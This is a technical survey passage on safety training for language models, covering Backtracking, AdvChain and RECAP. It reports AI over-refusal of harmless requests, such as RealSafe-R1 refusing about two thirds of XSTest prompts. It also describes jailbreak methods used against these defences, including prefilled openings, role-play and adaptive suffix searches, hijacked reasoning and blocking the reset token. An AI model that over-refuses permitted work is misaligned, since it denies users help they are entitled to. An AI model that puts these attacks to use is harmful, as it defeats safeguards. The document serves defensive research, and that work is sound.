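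A false reset wastes time and computation, but the user gets a safe answer either way. On the safety prompts, the first token the user would keep arrived about a second later on average, and useful tokens per second fell by about 12%. On ordinary conversations, where resets are rare, throughput hardly changed.

A provider can reduce the number of resets with a logit bias, a fixed number added to a token's score before the software converts scores into probabilities. A bias of −5 on the reset token divides the odds of a reset by about 150. This would lower a reset probability of 0.9999 only to about 0.985, but would lower a probability of 0.5 to below 0.01. The bias therefore mostly removes doubtful resets, which may be why a bias of −5 recovered most of the lost speed at a similar level of safety.

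With a bias of −20, which should suppress nearly all resets, the model gave unsafe answers about twice as often as with no bias. This rate of roughly 3% was still below the comparison model's 5.2%, so some of the improvement probably came from safer first attempts rather than from resetting.

Backtracking also helped when the models sampled tokens at random instead of always picking the most probable one. With one random sample per prompt, the comparison Llama's rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.2% to 14.4%, while the reset-trained Llama's rose from 1.5% to 2.8%. With ten samples, the comparison Llama gave at least one unsafe answer to 66% of the prompts and the reset-trained Llama to 16%.

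### Attackers who know about the reset token

For the attack tests, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker has a copy of the model's weights and knows how Backtracking works, but has to get the harmful answer through the provider's interface. The interface blocks the reset token in prompts and does not let users change the token's probability. These assumptions fit a company that publishes a model and also runs it as a commercial service.

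They tested a prefilled compliant opening, an automated search over long role-play prompts, and the suffix search that Qi and colleagues also used. They also ran an adaptive suffix search that tries to elicit the harmful answer while keeping the reset token improbable throughout that answer. It ran for up to an hour per prompt on a high-end graphics processor, about four times the usual effort. The table gives attack success rates and, for the reset-trained models, the percentage of outputs with a reset.

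| Attack | Gemma, no reset token | Gemma, reset-trained | Gemma, resets | Llama, no reset token | Llama, reset-trained | Llama, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled opening | 50.4 | 11.6 | 92.7 | 85.0 | 2.6 | 98.9 |
| Role-play search | 82.0 | 60.0 | 23.5 | 84.0 | 37.0 | 84.5 |
| Suffix search | 77.0 | 32.0 | 53.0 | 62.5 | 16.5 | 69.0 |
| Adaptive suffix search | 82.0 | 27.5 | 34.5 | 73.0 | 21.0 | 36.5 |

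The protection was strongest against prefills, which closely resemble the training examples. Even the models trained only with supervised fine-tuning reset after 57% to 67% of prefills, though they almost never reset on plain requests.

Against Llama, the adaptive search cut the reset rate from 69.0% to 36.5%, but it succeeded only 21.0% of the time, compared with 16.5% for the ordinary search. In at least 42% of cases the model neither reset nor gave a harmful answer. Suppressing the reset token seems to have made the search worse at eliciting harm. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) tested the same adaptive attack against a successor method. The attack succeeded 4.3% and 4.7% of the time on two benchmarks, the same as the ordinary search.

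The role-play prompts succeeded more often than the attack designed for this defence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these prompts look nothing like the training data. Llama reset in 84.5% of outputs, but the attack still succeeded in 37.0%, so in at least 21% of cases the model must have reset and then written another harmful answer. The reset removes the answer but leaves the manipulative request in place for the second attempt. The paper notes that a provider could return a fixed refusal after any reset. For Llama, that would have limited the attack's success rate to at most 15.5%, but every false reset would become an unexplained refusal, possibly of a harmless request.

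Zhang and colleagues write that all the models they tested are "far from providing adequate adversarial robustness against jailbreaking".

### Discarding an opening or reasoning past it

A reset deletes the unsafe opening only from what the user receives. The opening stays in the model's context while it writes the second answer, and Zhang and colleagues think this can help make that answer safer. A reasoning model that recovers also continues from text it has rejected, but that text is in its trace, so the user doesn't see it if the service shows only the final answer. Reasoning can also keep any useful parts of the opening, while a reset discards the whole opening from the answer.

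Resetting a long answer discards its good parts along with the harmful ones. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes pages of good code with a single offensive comment. Its method has the model rewrite only the offending passage. The successor method by Sel, Keshava and colleagues replaces the rewriting with a command to delete a stated number of preceding tokens.

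Resets are harder to hide when a service streams its answer, showing each token as the model produces it. *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, describes two options. The service can show unsafe text and then withdraw it, after the user may have read or copied it, or it can hold back the text until all checks are complete and lose the benefit of streaming. With a full reset, the service cannot be sure that the opening will survive until the answer is finished. The one-second delay that Zhang and colleagues measured therefore understates the wait if the service must guarantee that users never see discarded text. A command that deletes only a short passage needs a smaller buffer, as long as the buffer can hold the whole passage. A reasoning model can stream its final answer normally because the recovery has already happened in the trace, but the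 user has to wait for the trace to finish.

Neither approach keeps harmful text from someone who runs the model on their own machine, because they can read everything it writes, including the text before a reset. A reset also depends on one identifiable token, which anyone who controls decoding can block. Zhang and colleagues excluded this case from their tests. Sel and colleagues blocked the deletion commands in their successor method, and the attack success rate on a set of harmful queries rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for the model without this training. A model that recovers by reasoning has no single token to block, but someone who controls decoding can still rewrite its reasoning trace.

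### Backtracking on a reasoning model

Peng and colleagues later compared Backtracking with RECAP, their method of reinforcement learning from flawed reasoning prefixes, on the distilled Llama with 8 billion parameters. The table also includes the untrained model and ordinary supervised fine-tuning from their main results. RECAP builds on DAPO, a plain reinforcement learning algorithm. WildJailbreak and Fortress contain jailbreak prompts. On XSTest and the harmless part of Fortress, higher scores mean less over-refusal.

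| Test | Untrained | Supervised | Backtracking | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 57.83 | 73.48 | 84.44 | 96.81 | 99.68 |
| StrongReject, prefilled | 45.05 | 57.51 | 67.51 | 79.23 | 98.70 |
| WildJailbreak | 24.40 | 71.60 | 74.00 | 72.90 | 88.75 |
| Fortress | 60.83 | 74.25 | 78.52 | 68.86 | 86.84 |
| XSTest | 90.40 | 80.00 | 75.00 | 78.00 | 91.87 |
| Fortress, harmless | 90.00 | 82.40 | 82.00 | 82.80 | 91.80 |
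| MATH500 | 81.00 | 81.90 | 82.20 | 82.20 | 83.60 |
| GSM8K | 90.32 | 91.32 | 90.23 | 93.71 | 93.71 |
| AIME 2024 | 70.00 | 63.33 | 60.00 | 66.67 | 70.00 |

With a prefilled reasoning trace, Backtracking scored 67.51 and DAPO 79.23, a gap about as large as without the prefill. The prefill lowered both models' scores by about 17 points and the supervised model's by 16, so reset training gave the model hardly any extra resistance to bad openings. RECAP's score fell by one point. In the original experiment, by contrast, only 2.6% of prefill attacks succeeded against the reset-trained Llama-3-8B.

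Backtracking beat DAPO on Fortress, 78.52 to 68.86. Supervised fine-tuning alone scored 74.25, so more than half of that advantage may come from supervised training rather than the reset token. Backtracking also had the lowest XSTest score. This fits the many false resets in the original paper, although a model can refuse too often without resetting.

Peng and colleagues ran this comparison on a single model to show the strengths of their own method. Two of them, Chi and Smith, had also worked on Backtracking, so its poor scores are unlikely to be due to unfamiliarity with the method. They report no reset rates for the comparison, so it is unclear whether the model failed to reset or reset and then went wrong again.

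Zhang and colleagues designed Backtracking for chat answers, where unsafe text is usually easy to recognise. In a reasoning trace, the model may have to discuss a harmful request in some detail before it can decide how to respond, so it is much less clear when it should reset. Zhang and colleagues warned that reasoning errors could be harder to recognise than unsafe text.

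## Fine-tuning on reasoning that goes wrong and is corrected: AdvChain

AdvChain fine-tunes reasoning models on traces that contain a mistake, a correction explaining what was wrong, and the reasoning that resumes afterward. Backtracking, by contrast, discards an unsafe opening with one token. Zhu and colleagues released AdvChain in September 2025, and ICLR published it in 2026. The method needs only supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning, on 1,000 examples that a stronger model made by rewriting existing ones.

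### How safe reasoning drifts

To study how reasoning goes wrong, Zhu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-7B, a distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, with the same model fine-tuned on STAR-1, using harmful requests from WildJailbreak. STAR-1 is a public set of 1,000 harmful requests paired with flawless safety reasoning. The team split each trace into steps at blank lines and had GPT-4o rate every step separately, from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (clearly harmful). They kept only traces whose first steps scored 2 or less and whose final answer Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier judged harmful.

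In these traces the early steps often averaged below 1.5 and the last ones frequently exceeded 4. For harmless requests that the models had refused, GPT-4o rated how helpful each step was, and the average fell from above 4.5 at the start to below 2 in much of the second half. The researchers call both patterns the snowball effect and attribute them to training on flawless reasoning.

The selection fixes both ends of each curve, so only the middle is informative. Even there, a smooth average doesn't show that individual traces drift smoothly. Suppose ten traces each jump from 1 to 5 in a single step, each at a different tenth of the way through. Their average climbs in even steps of 0.4, although no trace drifts. The difference matters for training because a model can probably recognise a sudden jump more easily than a gradual drift. The drift also appeared in DeepSeek-R1-7B before any safety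 fine-tuning, so imitating flawless safety reasoning can't be the whole cause.

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) give a better idea of how often reasoning turns harmful. They ran 1,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts through four open models, including Qwen3-4B, and sorted the traces into five bands of harmfulness. For all four models, most traces fell into the least harmful band, so harmful reasoning seems to be uncommon in them. When the reasoning did become harmful, the answer tended to as well, so the models rarely recovered.

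### Building the examples

AdvChain uses two kinds of example. A temptation-correction example has a harmful request, and its trace leans towards complying before it turns back. A hesitation-correction example has a harmless request, and its trace leans towards refusing before it turns back. The recipe has four stages:

1. A strong "teacher" model writes an ordinary sound trace for the request, with steps $c_1$ to $c_n$.
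2. The teacher picks a point $k$ where a change of direction would read naturally and writes the error there. For a harmful request, the error rationalises the request and explores how to respond to it. For a harmless one, it misreads the request as dangerous and provisionally decides to refuse.
3. The teacher writes a correction that identifies the error, argues against it and steers back.
4. The full trace, $c_{\text{adv}}$, runs through the original steps up to the chosen point ($c_{1:k}$), then the error ($c_{\text{temp}}$), the correction ($c_{\text{corr}}$) and the remaining original steps ($c_{k+1:n}$). A final polish makes the text flow. The final answer $s$ stays as it was.

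For a hesitation-correction example, the hesitation $c_{\text{hesi}}$ replaces $c_{\text{temp}}$. In their experiment, Zhu and colleagues skipped the first stage and reused traces and answers from STAR-1 and a companion set of harmless requests. The table gives one hypothetical example of each kind.

| Part | Temptation-correction | Hesitation-correction |
|---|---|---|
| Request | [harmful request] | "How do I shoot a portrait in low light?" |
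| Original reasoning, up to step $k$ | Works out what the user wants and notes the danger | Recognises a photography question |
| Inserted error | Finds an excuse for the request and begins to consider an answer | Takes "shoot" to mean a gun and decides to refuse |
| Inserted correction | Rejects the excuse, restates the danger and drops the plan | Notices the word "portrait" and dismisses the alarm |
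| Rest of the original reasoning | Plans a refusal | Works out camera settings |
| Final answer | A short refusal | Advice on aperture and shutter speed |

Besides differing in length, Qi and colleagues' safety recovery examples switch to a refusal with no transition, while the AdvChain teacher writes the transition out. The error in AdvChain's examples also follows some sound reasoning that has often already noted the danger, so the model can recover by returning to its own earlier analysis. An attacker who writes the whole opening has no reason to include such analysis.

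The final dataset has 800 temptation-correction and 200 hesitation-correction examples. Training maximises the probability of the complete trace and answer:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,\,c_{\text{adv}},\,s)} \log P(c_{\text{adv}}, s \mid x;\theta)$$

Five passes over 1,000 examples in batches of 128 come to about 40 updates. The researchers trained five models: the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. All five descend from Alibaba's Qwen, since DeepSeek built its two smallest distilled models on Qwen bases. A wider range of model families would be useful, because in *Beyond SFT* (2025) the safety gains from supervised fine-tuning transferred unreliably between families and were often much weaker on models such as IBM's Granite.

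### Results on requests and jailbreaks

The comparison models include STAR-1 and SafeChain, each trained on 1,000 examples of safe reasoning, and RealSafe-R1, a published model trained on 15,000. Llama Guard 3 judged only the final answer. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The first six rows give attack success rates, and the last two give the percentage of harmless requests refused, so lower is better in every row.

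| Test | Untrained | STAR-1 | SafeChain | RealSafe-R1 | AdvChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 51.00 | 8.00 | 38.00 | 2.00 | 4.50 |
| StrongReject | 45.05 | 6.00 | 38.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| WildJailbreak, plain harmful requests | 28.46 | 11.67 | 24.67 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| SafeUnlearning jailbreaks | 45.35 | 28.05 | 39.65 | 8.14 | 9.30 |
| WildJailbreak jailbreaks | 26.00 | 17.33 | 24.00 | 4.80 | 9.00 |
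| Hijacked reasoning | 74.67 | 54.67 | 44.00 | 14.67 | 9.33 |
| XSTest, harmless | 16.80 | 42.00 | 28.80 | 66.40 | 18.00 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless | 10.40 | 33.33 | 14.67 | 60.60 | 12.67 |

STAR-1 is the most informative comparison because it supplied AdvChain's 800 harmful requests and their original reasoning. STAR-1 already did well on plain requests, and AdvChain improved on it by 3.5 to 10 points. AdvChain also cut the attack success rate by about half on one jailbreak set and two thirds on the other.

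With Qwen3-4B, AdvChain outperformed STAR-1 only against jailbreak attacks. On the SafeUnlearning jailbreaks, the attack success rate was 17.44% for AdvChain and 37.21% for STAR-1. STAR-1 had slightly lower rates on HarmBench (2.5% against 4.0%) and StrongReject (0.5% against 1.0%), and the two tied on plain WildJailbreak requests. These last three results contradict Zhu and colleagues' claim that AdvChain had a significantly lower attack success rate than STAR-1 across all model families and sizes.

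The AdvChain paper also describes its method as on par with RealSafe-R1, which used 15 times more data. This is roughly fair for the 7-billion-parameter model, although RealSafe-R1 did better on four of the five ordinary safety tests. The claim is generous for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where RealSafe-R1 did better on all five, scoring 2.33% against AdvChain's 11.63% on SafeUnlearning and 2.5% against 9.0% on StrongReject (lower is safer). The strongest evidence in AdvChain's favor is on over-refusal. RealSafe-R1 refused about two thirds of the harmless XSTest prompts, so part of its safety comes from refusing far too much, and a larger dataset of the same kind might not have helped.

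These results are hard to compare with those from other papers. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 65.00% attack success rate on HarmBench after STAR-1 fine-tuning of what appears to be the same 7-billion-parameter model, against 8.00% in the AdvChain paper. Its untrained model also did worse than the one in the AdvChain paper, at 79.75%. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports safety scores that correspond to 76.6% unsafe answers before STAR-1 training and 7.6% after it. Differences in judges, sampling settings and training recipes could all contribute, so only comparisons within one paper are of much use for judging the methods.

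### Hijacked reasoning

For the hijacking test, Zhu and colleagues chose 150 cases in which DeepSeek-R1-7B had refused safely. A teacher model rewrote each safe trace to include a turn towards compliance, and the tested models continued from the rewritten prefix. AdvChain gave 14 harmful answers, RealSafe-R1 gave 22 and STAR-1 gave 82. The difference between AdvChain and RealSafe-R1 is small and could be chance.

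The gaps were also small for Qwen3-4B. The untrained model gave harmful answers in 30.00% of cases, compared with 12.67% after training with STAR-1 and 8.67% after training with AdvChain. The two trained models differed by six answers, so practice with flawed reasoning seems to have mattered less for a model that already resisted the attack fairly well.

The test closely resembles the training data. In both, a teacher model adds a turn towards compliance to reasoning that starts out safe. The result shows that the model learned to recover from errors like those in its examples, but gives little evidence about how it handles other kinds of openings. Zhu and colleagues call the attack adaptive, but they took the 150 prefixes from the untrained DeepSeek model and describe no search for prefixes that would defeat a particular defence.

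The refusal rates also need careful reading, because software counted refusals by looking for typical phrases. After hijacking, 74.67% of the untrained DeepSeek model's answers were harmful and 35.33% counted as refusals. These add up to 110%, so at least one answer in ten contained both a refusal phrase and harmful content. The over-refusal rates in the table depend on the same method.

### Over-refusal, mathematics and code

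AdvChain left over-refusal rates close to those of the original models. On XSTest, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 16.80% to 18.00% and Qwen3-4B's from 10.80% to 12.50%, while STAR-1 raised them to 42.00% and 26.80%. Zhu and colleagues credit the hesitation-correction examples, but these were also the only examples with harmless requests in AdvChain's training data, and STAR-1's training data contained only harmful requests. Adding 200 harmless requests with normal, helpful reasoning might have achieved much of the same effect, but the September 2025 version of the paper does not test that.

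AdvChain's ablation varies the ratio of temptation-correction to hesitation-correction examples while keeping the total at 1,000. More temptation-correction examples lowered the attack success rate, and more hesitation-correction examples lowered the refusal rate on harmless requests. Developers can therefore adjust the ratio to favor one improvement or the other. The ablation doesn't show that the inserted errors cause the method's gains, since every mixture contains them.

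General ability changed little. Scores on the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and AIME 2024 and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench changed by between −1.97 and +0.60 points, and five of the six scores dropped slightly. The largest drop, on AIME 2024, amounts to less than one of that benchmark's 30 problems.

### Training the model to write the error

The training objective covers the whole trace, including the mistake. For a temptation-correction example it splits into four parts:

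$$\begin{aligned}\log P(c_{\text{adv}},s\mid x)={}&\log P(c_{1:k}\mid x)+\log P(c_{\text{temp}}\mid x,c_{1:k})\\&+\log P(c_{\text{corr}}\mid x,c_{1:k},c_{\text{temp}})\\&+\log P(c_{k+1:n},s\mid x,c_{1:k},c_{\text{temp}},c_{\text{corr}})\end{aligned}$$

The second part teaches the model to write the temptation, and the third teaches it to recover. Qi and colleagues' objective and Backtracking's fine-tuning both leave out the part that corresponds to the temptation.

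To see why this could matter, let $q$ be the probability that the model begins to rationalise a harmful request, and $r$ the probability that it recovers once it has. Ignoring other routes to a harmful answer, the model gives one with probability $q(1-r)$. A hypothetical model with $q=0.2$ and $r=0.5$ fails 10% of the time. If training raises $r$ to 0.95 without changing $q$, the failure rate drops to 1%. If the same training also raises $q$ to 0.9, the rate is 4.5%. The model is still safer than before, but it loses much of the benefit, and an attacker now needs to disrupt only the correction. All 800 harmful requests in the AdvChain data come with a temptation, so a model that imitated the data perfectly would have $q=1$.

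Other researchers leave the flawed text out of the loss for this reason. *Small Language Model Can Self-correct* (2024) trains on wrong answers followed by corrections. It excludes the wrong answers from the loss because the aim is for the model to correct its mistakes, not to make them on purpose first. *STAR-S* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) excludes its flawed reasoning prefixes "to prevent the model from learning flawed reasoning".

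Training on the mistakes as well as the corrections may help, because if a model learns to make its mistakes in the teacher's style, the corrections it has learned will fit them better. Corrected errors can also be useful in pretraining. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained models on synthetic mathematics problems and found that solutions with errors and immediate corrections led to higher accuracy than the same amount of error-free data. Kim and Kumar go further and reward harmful reasoning outright, as a form of exploration, while separately rewarding a safe final answer. In their first attempt, the reasoning kept growing more harmful, the habit spread to harmless requests, and the answers to those requests became less helpful. They got the training under control by applying each reward only to its own part of the output. Forty updates of supervised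 fine-tuning also encourage harmful reasoning, but much more weakly.

Training on the same 1,000 examples with the inserted errors excluded from the loss could settle the question for AdvChain, but the September 2025 version doesn't include that experiment. It also doesn't report how often the trained models write a temptation of their own. Zhu and colleagues scored the harmfulness of each step in their training examples and found the expected rise and fall, but those scores don't show whether the trained models reason the same way. The attack success rates don't show this either, because they cover only the final answers.

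### Can a model learn to correct its own errors by imitation?

The teacher wrote both the errors and the corrections, so the trained model may have learned only to correct a teacher's errors. The jailbreak results are encouraging because AdvChain still clearly outperformed STAR-1 when the model wrote its own trace. But these results don't distinguish recovery from prevention, since a model that refuses from the beginning gets the same score as one that starts to comply and then refuses.

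Experiments outside safety disagree about what models learn from imitating corrections. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) fine-tuned a model on correction data collected from a base model and found only a 1.8% gain from the second attempt, because fine-tuning biased the model towards leaving its first answer nearly unchanged. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) pushed models off topic by altering their internal activations while they wrote. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on corrections, with the off-topic text excluded from the loss, made it try to correct itself more often, but its attempts were no more likely to improve the answer. The worry with AdvChain is that a model could likewise learn how a correction sounds without getting better at correcting itself. However, the steering stayed on during the second attempt,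 which may have limited how good any correction could be.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) studied a blind spot in which models fail to fix errors in their own output but can fix the same errors when someone else presents them. Fine-tuning on error-correction traces reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. Distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, which had learned from 600,000 reasoning traces containing corrections, had a blind spot 84.1% smaller on average than their base models. AdvChain's DeepSeek models therefore probably already tended to correct their own errors before safety training, and 1,000 examples may have needed only to extend that tendency to harmful requests.

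In the *Self-ReSET* paper, Zhang and colleagues name AdvChain among the methods that train a model on fixed traces from an expert. They argue that such traces cover only a small part of the mistakes a model can make, and that the model's own mistakes change as training proceeds. They propose on-policy training instead, in which the model practises on openings it has just written. The argument is plausible, but they did not test AdvChain, and the two supervised methods they did test, STAR-1 and SafeChain, both train on sound reasoning. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their own examples depend on the quality of the teacher and may not cover every kind of safety violation.

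Supervised fine-tuning can use the model's own errors instead of a teacher's. In STAR-S, Wu and colleagues take a flawed prefix from the base model's unguided output, place it at the start of the trace, and have the model reason its way to a safe response with written safety rules in the prompt. If the model fails, they add a hint that the request is harmful and the prefix may be flawed. They fine-tune the model on the successful attempts, without the rules in the prompt, and use the improved model to write the next round of data.

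On a 14-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model, the average safety score over six jailbreak benchmarks was 93.56, compared with 81.11 for ordinary fine-tuning on data written under the same rules. For Qwen3-14B, the scores were 94.15 and 87.39. The two methods differ in the flawed prefixes, the hints and the repeated rounds, so the gain can't be attributed only to the model's practice on its own errors.

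## Reinforcement learning from flawed reasoning prefixes: RECAP

RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling) is a reinforcement learning method that starts a model's reasoning with a flawed opening, lets the model finish, and rewards it for the final answer. Unlike AdvChain and STAR-S, which give a model finished recoveries to imitate, RECAP has the model produce its own corrections and makes the successful attempts more probable. Peng and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, first posted the method in October 2025 and revised their paper on 31 August 2026.

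### Making the flawed openings

The openings are counter-aligned prefills, fluent reasoning prefixes that point away from the desired behaviour. They lean towards compliance on harmful requests and towards refusal on harmless ones. A model that continues in the same direction gives the wrong answer in both cases and earns a low reward.

For harmful requests, the openings come from the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen, a weakly aligned model that scored 35.94 on StrongReject. The researchers sampled five reasoning traces per request, using settings that produced varied samples, and classified them with Llama Guard. They kept a trace labeled unsafe or, if all five were labeled safe, the one with the least confident label. They then cut that trace to its first 500 words. Because Llama Guard classified the full trace, the shortened version may be milder than its label suggests.

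For harmless requests, Peng and colleagues needed openings that lean towards refusal. They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on the harmful requests and refusals in STAR-1 to make it refuse too much, then took the openings from its reasoning on harmless requests. They describe no filter for these openings, and some may lean towards helping, since a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on STAR-1 refused only 42% of XSTest's harmless prompts in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

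One of the paper's examples uses the XSTest question about killing a Python process. The supplied opening is a statement that the question is unsafe and that the model will refuse. A model trained with plain reinforcement learning then refuses. The RECAP model at first sticks to giving no instructions in its trace, but then offers "alternative solutions" that are the ordinary ways of stopping a Python process, and lists them in its final answer. It never states in the trace that the opening was wrong. The reward depends only on the request and the final answer, so the model can recover either by explicitly rejecting the opening or by moving away from it without comment.

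The training corpus has 5,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, 1,000 are harmless but likely to provoke a refusal, and 3,000 are mathematics problems. Half of the harmful and harmless prompts, about a fifth of the corpus, come with a flawed opening to the model's reasoning. The other half have no opening, so that the model also practises starting its own reasoning. The mathematics problems have no openings either. The researchers prepared all the openings before training and did not update them as the model changed.

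### The training objective

RECAP runs on DAPO, an algorithm from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong that *DAPO* (2025) introduced for training on competition mathematics. DAPO keeps GRPO's basic idea of scoring each rollout against the others in its group. For a prompt $x$, which includes the flawed opening if there is one, the current model samples $G=16$ rollouts $o_1$ to $o_G$. The update then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to maximise

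$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\;\sum_{t\ge t_0(x)}L_{i,t}\right],\qquad L_{i,t}=\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;\bar r_{i,t}\hat A_i\big)$$

where

$$r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid x,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid x,o_{i,<t})},\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

GRPO calculates the advantage $\hat A_i$ from the reward $R_i$ and uses it to weight rollout $i$. The ratio $r_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $o_{i,t}$ under the model being updated, $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the rollouts, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. It starts at 1 and rises as the update makes the token more probable. Maximising $r_{i,t}\hat A_i$ alone would raise the probability of every token in an above-average rollout and lower the probability of every token in a below-average one, without limit.

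The second ratio, $\bar r_{i,t}$, limits the update by clipping $r_{i,t}$ to the range from $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ to $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$. Peng and colleagues use DAPO's settings of 0.2 and 0.28. Once a token in a good rollout has become 1.28 times as probable as before, the minimum switches to the clipped value, and raising the token's probability further doesn't increase the objective until the next batch of rollouts. A token in a bad rollout stops contributing to the gradient once it has lost a fifth of its probability.

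GRPO normally clips the probability ratio at 0.2 on both sides. DAPO raised the upper limit because a fixed ratio hardly constrains tokens that are already likely but keeps unlikely ones from rising much. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 under the old limit. Recovery probably depends on such tokens, since the words that depart from a fluent opening start out improbable. If every batch raised such a token's probability by the maximum, it would take 22 batches to get from 0.01 to above 0.5 with the old limit and 16 with the new one.

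The sum over tokens begins at $t_0(x)$, which is the first token if the prompt has no flawed opening and the first token after the injected text if it has one. The total token count $N$ used to average the update also excludes the injected tokens. The injected text therefore influences what the model writes, but the update does not directly train the model to produce or avoid that text.

The advantages, more than this exclusion, keep the model from learning to produce bad openings, which was the worry with AdvChain's training on complete traces. All 16 rollouts share the same opening and their advantages add up to zero, so at the start of an update the gradient contributions from each injected token would cancel even if the sum included them. The exclusion does prevent dilution. A 500-word opening is about 650 tokens, so if the model's continuations average 325 tokens, counting the injected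 text in the denominator would shrink that prompt's contribution to a third.

DAPO also discards groups whose rewards are all equal, since they provide no training signal. On mathematics problems, it keeps sampling until the batch contains only prompts with both right and wrong answers. Going from plain GRPO to full DAPO raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 30% to 50%, and this filter, which the team added last, accounted for 8 of those 20 points. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes the filter as DAPO's remedy for training instability caused by zero gradients. RECAP's rewards are often fractions, so its version of the filter drops a prompt if every rollout's reward is exactly 0 or if every reward is above a threshold $\tau$.

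### One group of rollouts

The reward source depends on the kind of prompt. For harmful requests, the reward is the raw score, not the yes-or-no label, from Granite Guardian, IBM's 8-billion-parameter safety classifier. For harmless requests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gives 0 for a refusal, 0.5 if it is unclear whether the answer helped, and 1 for a helpful answer. A program checks the mathematics answers.

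Suppose that a harmful request comes with a flawed opening, and that 4 of the 16 rollouts recover and earn a reward of 0.9, while the other 12 follow the opening and earn 0.1. The mean is $(4\times0.9+12\times0.1)/16=0.3$. The standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4\times(0.6)^2+12\times(0.2)^2}{16}}=\sqrt{0.12}\approx0.346$$

Each recovery gets an advantage of $0.6/0.346\approx+1.73$, and each failure gets $-0.2/0.346\approx-0.58$. The total advantage of the four recoveries is equal in size to that of the twelve failures, with the opposite sign.

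The algorithm doesn't identify which sentence led a rollout to recover. It gives every generated token in a recovered rollout the same weight, including any that continued the harmful plan before the recovery. Comparing rollouts within the group corrects much of this. If all 16 rollouts begin by continuing the opening with the same sentence, their contributions to the update on that sentence cancel. The update falls mainly on the tokens where successful and failed rollouts differ, for instance where some raise a doubt about the request and others don't.

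If no rollout recovers from the opening and all 16 earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the prompt. A group in which no rollout recovers but the rewards differ slightly is worse in one respect, because dividing by the standard deviation turns a trivial difference between harmful answers into a push as strong as the one from real recoveries. For example, if four harmful answers score 0.03 and twelve score 0.01, the mean is 0.015, the standard deviation is 0.0087, and the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. The filter removes a group only if all its rewards are exactly 0, so it would keep this one.

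How often this happens depends on how often the model can already recover. If a rollout has a 5% chance of escaping a given opening, 44% of groups contain no escape. At a 1% chance, 85% contain none. The models that Peng and colleagues trained were in a much better position, because the distilled Llama with 8 billion parameters already gave safe answers to 45% of StrongReject requests after an unsafe 200-word opening. That figure is an average, so there may be openings the model never escapes, but most groups must have contained both successes and failures. A flawed opening also makes requests that the model has nearly mastered difficult again, which increases the learning signal. On the measure that Kim and colleagues used, a 45% success rate gives a signal of 0.50, almost the maximum. The same model reaches about 97% on plain StrongReject requests with ordinary reinforcement learning, which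 gives a signal of only 0.17.

### Learning from its own continuations

Training is on-policy when the model learns from text it has just written, and off-policy otherwise. Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's traces is off-policy. RECAP is a mixture, because another model writes the opening of the reasoning but the update uses only text written by the model being trained.

On-policy training reweights outputs the model already sometimes produces, so it can leave most of the model's other behaviour unchanged. Imitation trains the model towards the teacher's phrasing, even when the model would not write that way itself, and this may overwrite skills that the safety examples don't cover (catastrophic forgetting). *Beyond SFT* compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on STAR-1, SafeChain and a third set of safety traces, using a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and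 Qwen3-8B. Reinforcement learning gave larger safety gains and preserved more of the models' reasoning ability. The paper gives better generalisation and less forgetting as the likely explanation, but did not isolate their effects.

A teacher can also show a model a recovery that it would never find by itself, which reinforcement learning can't do. For example, STAR-S adds a hint to the prompt for its hardest prefixes, while RECAP depends on the model happening to recover in one of its own rollouts.

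Peng and colleagues' own results also favour reinforcement learning on only some benchmarks. Plain DAPO, without flawed openings, beat STAR-1 by 16 to 20 points on StrongReject. On the jailbreak prompts in Fortress, it gained only 8 to 10 points over the untrained models and finished 10 to 11 points behind STAR-1. On the WildJailbreak prompts, it gained more than 40 points and finished within about 3 points of STAR-1.

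### Results on two models

The researchers trained the distilled Llama with 8 billion parameters and the distilled Qwen with 14 billion. GPT-4o judged safety and helpfulness. Fortress contains 500 jailbreak prompts written by experts, each with its own scoring guide, and a set of harmless requests. In the table, "prefilled" means the model continues from unsafe reasoning generated by the distilled Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters. Higher is better in every row.

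| Test | Llama, untrained | Llama, STAR-1 | Llama, DAPO | Llama, RECAP | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, STAR-1 | Qwen, DAPO | Qwen, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 57.83 | 77.00 | 96.81 | 99.68 | 68.69 | 82.74 | 99.04 | 99.04 |
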